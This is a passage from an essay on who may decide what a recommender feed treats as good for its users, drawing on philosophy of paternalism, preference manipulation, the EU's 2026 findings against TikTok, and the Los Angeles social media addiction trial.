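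Her standard concerns what people are able to do rather than what they choose. Someone who fasts with food in the cupboard could eat, unlike someone who is starving. By this standard, the viewer's long runs are his own business as long as he could still stop, see his friends and stay healthy. Injuries that leave him unable to walk well at fifty would count against the change, even if he was glad of it. This standard gives a clearer answer than the three sets of preferences, but it openly depends on a view about what matters in a human life.

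### Education, acquired taste and manipulation

Few people object to a teacher whose pupils end up loving Bach. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that how a person comes to have a preference matters, as well as the preference itself. They cite Colburn's argument that unconscious influences interfere with autonomy because the person can't correctly understand why he has the resulting preference. On this account, learning and character planning (deliberately shaping one's own preferences) are acceptable. The fitness viewer's change may not be, if he believes that he simply outgrew the short workouts and doesn't know that the site promoted harder videos because they kept similar users watching. But many ordinary tastes would fail the same test. Most people don't think their parents manipulated them into liking the food they grew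 up with, even though they can't explain why they like it.

Another test is whether the person permitted the change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe self-development as a change that a person starts himself, and manipulation as a deliberate change by an outsider without his permission. They think manipulation can happen in the open, so telling people how a feed works would not be enough to excuse it. They criticise the penalty on unnatural shifts because some users welcome the changes that content causes, and they give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them.

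They therefore want recommenders to learn people's *meta-preferences*, essentially their second-order desires, which they consider more stable than everyday likes and dislikes. A site could also warn people before showing them something likely to change their tastes, as film classifications warn about content. If the fitness viewer had said at the start that he wished he enjoyed exercise, he would have authorised part of what happened, but presumably not the injuries.

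It would be hard to ask a user fairly for permission to change his preferences. He might accept "these videos may help you enjoy harder exercise" and refuse "these videos may lead you to neglect your friends", though both might be accurate. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could change someone's meta-preferences and then get his permission. Their definition of manipulation is also hard to apply when an algorithm changes people's tastes without anyone at the company intending it.

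A company could instead show the viewer the full history of his recommendations, explain why the site chose them, and ask whether he still endorses the result. This test is stricter than checking only whether he is sincere. He might have second thoughts, while a music pupil who learned how her teacher had chosen the pieces probably wouldn't. But he would be judging the history with the tastes it gave him, and for the same reason a convert to a harmful regime could pass the test.

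An engineer who applies any of these tests doesn't have to decide how much exercise is good for anyone, which helps when users disagree about it. But she has to accept that understanding, permission or later endorsement is what makes an influence legitimate. She also has to explain why schools may shape children who neither understand the process nor agree to it. Later endorsement can't be the whole explanation, because the convert also endorses his regime. The most obvious addition is that learning to read is good for children.

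## Who may decide what is good for users

Most people accept that schools and parents may decide some of what is good for children, but nobody has given a similar role to a company that ranks posts for adults, or to its engineers. If a feed's objective includes a judgement about what is good for people, it matters who makes that judgement and whether users can refuse it.

### The argument against paternalism

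Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their consent. John Stuart Mill gave the classic objection in *On Liberty* (1859), where he held that an adult's own good is not a sufficient reason to force her to do anything. Applied to feeds, the argument has three premises:

1. An adult should have the final say on matters that mainly concern herself.
2. What she reads and watches mainly concerns herself.
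3. A company that ranks posts by its own view of what is good for her overrides her choices without her consent.
4. So a company should not rank posts that way.

Mill supported premise 1 partly by arguing that people usually know and care more about their own lives than anyone else does. This argument is weaker when someone lacks a relevant fact, such as who is paying the presenter of an investment video. Another defence is that a person's life is her own, mistakes included, which doesn't depend on her being well informed. Neither defence covers children, whom Mill excluded.

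Premise 2 is plausible for home-renovation videos and celebrity gossip, but less so for politics or vaccines. A company that demotes a false claim about measles can cite the interests of people who might catch the disease. Mill's principle allows interference to prevent harm to others, so the demotion need not be paternalistic.

Premise 3 is true of some rankings but not all. If a user follows an account and the company hides that account's posts because they might upset her, it goes against something she asked for. But when the company picks one stranger's post over thousands of others, it isn't overriding a choice she made. She can also search for posts that the feed leaves out, though only if she knows they exist.

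### Whether a feed can avoid steering people

Defenders of nudging reply that every feed, even a newest-first one, influences what people choose. A company that declines to judge what is good for its users therefore still influences their choices, and has chosen to let something else determine how.

A recommender has to rank something first, but that doesn't justify steering people in any particular direction. A canteen manager also has to put some dish first. She might choose the salad because it is healthy, the pie because it is profitable, or whatever the kitchen finishes first. Having to choose doesn't justify any of these choices. A betting company could use the same argument to defend a feed full of gambling videos.

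Opponents of paternalism can also accept that every feed steers people. Political philosophers distinguish neutral effects from neutral justifications. A rule has neutral effects if it doesn't favour one way of life over another, and probably no ranking meets that standard. It has a neutral justification if people can defend it without claiming that one way of life is better than another. For example, a newest-first feed favours people who post often, but a company could adopt it because users find it easy to predict, without believing that hearing from frequent posters is good for them. The company would influence its users without being paternalistic, because paternalism depends on the reason for the interference.

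It is harder for a company to claim that it is neutral about what is good for users once it knows how its design affects them. Suppose a company introduced autoplay for convenience, then learned that it keeps a fifth of users up later than they intended. Keeping autoplay may still be right, since the other users may like it. But the company would be accepting a known harm to some users for the benefit of others, and could no longer say that it lets users decide what is good for them.

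### Helping people with their own aims

A navigation app that directs a driver around a closed road helps her get where she wants to go. If its designers sent her to a museum because they thought museums were good for people, they would replace her aim with their own. Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", a condition meant to rule out this kind of substitution.

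The distinction is clear in simple cases. If a viewer sets herself a 30-minute limit and the app closes when she reaches it, the company is carrying out her decision. If she has set no limit and the company decides that 30 minutes is enough for anyone, it is imposing its own standard.

In many real cases, the user chooses the aim and the company chooses the means. For example, a user might tell an app that she wants to sleep better, and the company might stop recommending videos to her after eleven at night. That choice makes no sense if she works nights. The vaguer the aim, the more the company has to decide for her. If she said only "I want to live well", the company could use that to justify almost anything.

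A company can reduce this problem by asking users to confirm the means as well as the aim, and by making the arrangement easy to cancel. But easy cancellation may make the arrangement useless to someone who wanted protection from her own decisions at midnight. She might prefer a limit that she can change only the next morning. A company that offers one still serves her aims, even though it refuses what she asks for that night.

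### Designers decide and disclose

A company's staff could choose the objective and tell the public what they chose. X has published ranking weights, and Facebook described how its staff identified clickbait. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Disclosure lets researchers and journalists criticise a ranking, and may discourage companies from choosing one they would be embarrassed to defend.

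Users who learn about a rule can't necessarily change it. Someone who discovers that X gives a reply ten times the weight of a like can object or leave, but leaving is hard if their friends stay. Disclosure therefore protects users best when they have another platform to move to. Companies also decide how much to reveal. Facebook never announced the size of its clickbait penalties, so publishers knew what the company disliked but not how heavily it was penalized.

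### Users choose for themselves

Another answer is to let each user decide, through buttons and settings or a choice of algorithms. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The social network Bluesky goes further and lets people choose among feeds that other users and organisations have built. Someone who wants a feed without outrage can pick one built with that aim, and switch if it disappoints them.

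These choices matter only if the controls work. Origo's Hungarian news report *A TikTok egyik legfontosabb gombja nem is működik mindig?* ("One of TikTok's most important buttons doesn't always work?", 2026) describes a test by researchers at Northeastern University. They trained each automated account on cooking, fitness or sports betting by having it watch more than 200 videos on the topic. Some accounts then pressed "Not interested" on unwanted videos, while others scrolled past them. At first, the button mostly worked better than scrolling. But when the accounts stopped pressing it, the rejected topics soon returned, cooking especially fast.

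The researchers object mainly to the inconsistency, because users can't predict when the button will stop working. They want TikTok to make it work the same way for every kind of content. TikTok would still have to decide how long a rejection should last. Someone tired of cooking videos may want them back in a month, while someone trying to give up gambling may never want to see betting videos again. TikTok could ask users how long they want a rejection to last, but each extra question makes the control more work to use.

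The test used automated accounts with long viewing records, so it doesn't show how often real users have this problem. Even a perfectly reliable button would help only the people who press it. Users mostly keep the default settings, so a company that offers choices still decides a great deal by choosing the default. Individual controls also can't help the students who would prefer a world without TikTok but don't want to be the only ones to leave, because they need a decision that applies to everyone.

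### Affected people deliberate

Companies could instead ask the people affected by a system to discuss and set its values together. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with a charity that matches donated food with organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each helped build models of how they thought the algorithm should allocate donations, and the models voted on where each donation should go. Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs, and the process made the allocation fairer.

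That system served a limited group with a shared purpose. A global feed has billions of users who want very different things from it. Most would never take part, so the company would need a panel to represent them and would have to decide who belongs on it. Non-users might also have a claim to join if the feed affects elections.

The panel would need a rule for combining its members' views. In the earlier example of two headlines about dentists, the honest one ranks first if a finished read counts more than 2.5 times as much as a click. If 60 of the panel's 100 members want a finished read to count twice as much as a click and the other 40 want it to count ten times as much, the median is 2, which puts the teasing headline first, while the mean is 5.2, which puts the honest one first. Both rules count every member equally, and deliberation about headlines wouldn't settle which is fairer.

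A panel has more authority than a handful of engineers to decide for a community, particularly on matters that affect everyone, such as public debate. Its authority to decide what is good for an individual adult is less clear. If a majority votes to demote celebrity gossip as a waste of time, it overrules the people who enjoy gossip, just as a company's staff would. A panel could avoid this by setting a default that individuals can change.

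### The state sets limits

A government can require every company to make the same change, so that none loses users by acting alone. It can also use force, which makes paternalism more worrying in a government than in a company. Many people therefore want the state to prevent only clear harms and otherwise leave everyone free to pursue their own idea of a good life.

Preventing harm to users requires less agreement about values than deciding what is good for them. People who disagree about whether novels are better than comics will mostly agree that it is bad for a teenager's eating disorder to get worse. The main theories of wellbeing support this judgement, because the illness is painful, the teenager would probably want to be rid of it if well informed, and it damages their health and friendships.

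"Harm" is still an evaluative word. To harm someone is, roughly, to make her worse off, and applying that definition requires some view of what counts as worse. The advantage of limiting the state to preventing harm is that people share the relevant values in serious cases, though less so in milder ones. A documentary about a famine makes viewers sad, but many would deny that it harms them. People also disagree about whether losing an hour's sleep for an enjoyable evening is a harm.

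Whether a feed harms someone also depends on what it is compared with. A feed might leave someone better off than she would be with no feed, but worse off than with the best feed the company could have offered. If falling short of the best feed counts as harm, a duty to prevent harm is also a duty to promote the good, and the state again needs a detailed view of how people should live. A narrower rule could apply only when there is evidence that a design makes serious damage to health more likely. Officials would still have to decide how serious the damage must be and how much risk is acceptable.

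### The European Commission's findings against TikTok

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. The European Commission began investigating TikTok under the Act in 2024. It issued preliminary findings on addictive design in February 2026, on the protection of minors in July, and on "rabbit holes" in November, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*.

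The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender as addictive features. The Commission is concerned that constantly rewarding users with new content fuels the urge to keep scrolling and shifts their brains into "autopilot mode". It cites research that this may lead to compulsive behaviour and reduce self-control.

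The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, concerns what people see as well as how long they watch. The more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more videos of that kind TikTok recommends. The Commission thinks repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage mental health, especially in minors and vulnerable adults. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* gives more detail on the safeguards and remedies.

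| | February: addictive design | November: "rabbit holes" |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged failure to assess risk | TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as minors' use at night and how often people open the app | TikTok did not adequately assess how ranking by engagement could draw people into harmful content |
| Safeguards the Commission considers weak | Screen-time tools that are easy to dismiss, and parental controls that take time and skill | Measures to vary the feed, and the "not interested" button |
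| Suggested changes | Disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender | Rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly |
| What it treats as bad for users | Loss of control over their own use | Sadness, anxiety, low self-esteem and worsening illness |

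The February finding resembles the models in which an impulsive self keeps watching after a reflective self would have stopped. But being on autopilot isn't bad in itself. A man who planned to watch football clips for twenty minutes after work, and does so without thinking, hasn't lost control. The finding is stronger evidence of lost control for people who stay longer than they meant to.

The signs of compulsive use that the Commission lists don't measure what people meant to do. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesman said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok, and that it is by far the platform 13- to 18-year-olds use most after midnight. Most people would find these figures worrying without asking whether the children regret their use, because they think children need sleep, which is a judgement about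 what is good for children. The same hours of use by an adult who works nights would show very little.

The Commission also objects that people can easily dismiss the screen-time tools. TikTok could answer that those who dismiss a reminder have decided to keep watching. The behaviour fits both readings, but most participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment set binding limits for themselves, which suggests that many people want something stricter than a reminder. This is stronger evidence for offering firm limits to everyone than for imposing them. The law firm Schjødt notes in *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* that the Commission wants TikTok to redesign core features rather than rely on optional controls, and that this has complex implications for users' autonomy.

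The November finding applies a standard of mental health, which doesn't depend on what users want, but its suggested remedies give more weight to what users say they want. Society for Computers & Law reports the Commission's view that TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time more weight than people's explicit requests to see less of something. Suppose a feed scores each video by its predicted viewing time in seconds, and subtracts 10 if the user has rejected similar videos. If she has rejected weight-loss videos, a new one with a predicted 40 seconds scores 30, which still ranks it above a cooking video with a predicted 25. The penalty would have to exceed 15 for the cooking video to rank first.

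Relying more on explicit preferences would help this user, because what she asks for is also good for her health. It wouldn't help someone with an eating disorder who asks for more weight-loss videos. To protect her, TikTok would have to limit such videos against her stated wishes. Removing viewing time as a signal would also leave the system with less evidence about people who rarely give feedback, so the likes and complaints of the most active users might have more influence on everyone's feed.

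TikTok denies both findings. In a statement to Gizmodo, it called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them. According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok responded in November that the Commission had made fundamentally inaccurate statements and that users have direct and intuitive control over what they see. The Northeastern test is some evidence against the claim about user control.

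Neither finding is a final decision. TikTok can respond, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Outsiders have had little chance to check the reasoning behind the first finding. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal commentary site, noted in March that the Commission had not yet published the full February findings, and that its press release didn't name the articles of the Act that TikTok may have breached.

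A state could change the design for everyone, or it could keep children off social media altogether, as several governments have considered doing. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, Lisa Dittmer of Amnesty International argued that governments should tackle harmful design instead, because they also have a duty to protect children's right to take part in the digital world. Her approach would restrict companies more and children less than a ban would, but it would also affect adults, who would lose infinite scroll whether or not it harmed them.

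### The Los Angeles trial

An American jury considered similar complaints in a lawsuit by a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or KGM. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. She began using YouTube at six, and Instagram before its minimum age of 13. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants.

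Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified on 11 February 2026. *Instagram CEO denies addiction claims in landmark US trial* (The Star, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was important to distinguish clinical addiction from problematic use. He told the court that he had probably used the word "addiction" too casually when he once applied it to social media in a podcast. *Instagram chief grilled over his previous use of ‘addiction’ to describe smartphones* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he defined problematic use as "someone spending more time on Instagram than they feel good about" and said that this definitely happens.

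Clinicians diagnose addiction, and someone can meet the criteria while insisting that she is fine. Mosseri's definition of problematic use depends instead on how the user feels about her use. By this definition, a woman who spends eight hours a day on Instagram and feels fine about it has no problem, even though one who feels guilty about twenty minutes a day does. An opponent of paternalism might welcome that result for adults. It is harder to accept for a child, who may feel good about spending all day on an app because she hasn't yet learned what she is missing.

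Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, relied on a version of the argument from choice. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that he asked the jury why people would keep using a product if they felt they weren't having a good experience. Kaley's testimony suggested an answer. She said she had craved approval so much that she used to run to the school bathroom to count her likes, while she withdrew from friends and family and developed depression. The companies replied that her problems had other causes, including abuse at home indicated in her medical records, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

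On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that jurors decided the companies knew their platforms were or were likely to be dangerous to minors and failed to warn adequately of the danger. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70%. Two of the twelve jurors consistently disagreed, but only nine had to agree. The legal test was whether the companies' negligence had been a "substantial factor" in the harm, so the jury did not have to find that social media was the only or main cause of Kaley's illness.

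The judge told jurors to disregard the content Kaley saw, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects companies from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers therefore concentrated on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, so the jury didn't have to decide which posts were good for her. It did have to regard what happened to her as harm, but few people would dispute that depression is harmful.

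Design and content are hard to separate completely, because people won't scroll for hours through content that bores them. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Meta and Google a new trial. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content", according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. The Commission's February finding against TikTok is compatible with judging design separately from content, but its November finding is not, because a rabbit hole of innocuous videos is unlikely to harm anyone's mental health.

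ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies appealed in July, and the appeals appear to be pending. After the judge's June ruling, Meta said the case was an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment.

Meta also lost a case in New Mexico, where a jury ordered it to pay $375 million the day before the Los Angeles verdict. Michigan Public reports that the jury found Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. In August, Meta reached settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every American state and territory, and agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that Snap, the last remaining defendant in a second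 Los Angeles trial due to begin in November, settled two days before opening statements. Settlements can change a feed sooner than years of appeals would, but lawyers and officials negotiate them in private, and the teenagers who will use the redesigned apps have no vote on the terms.
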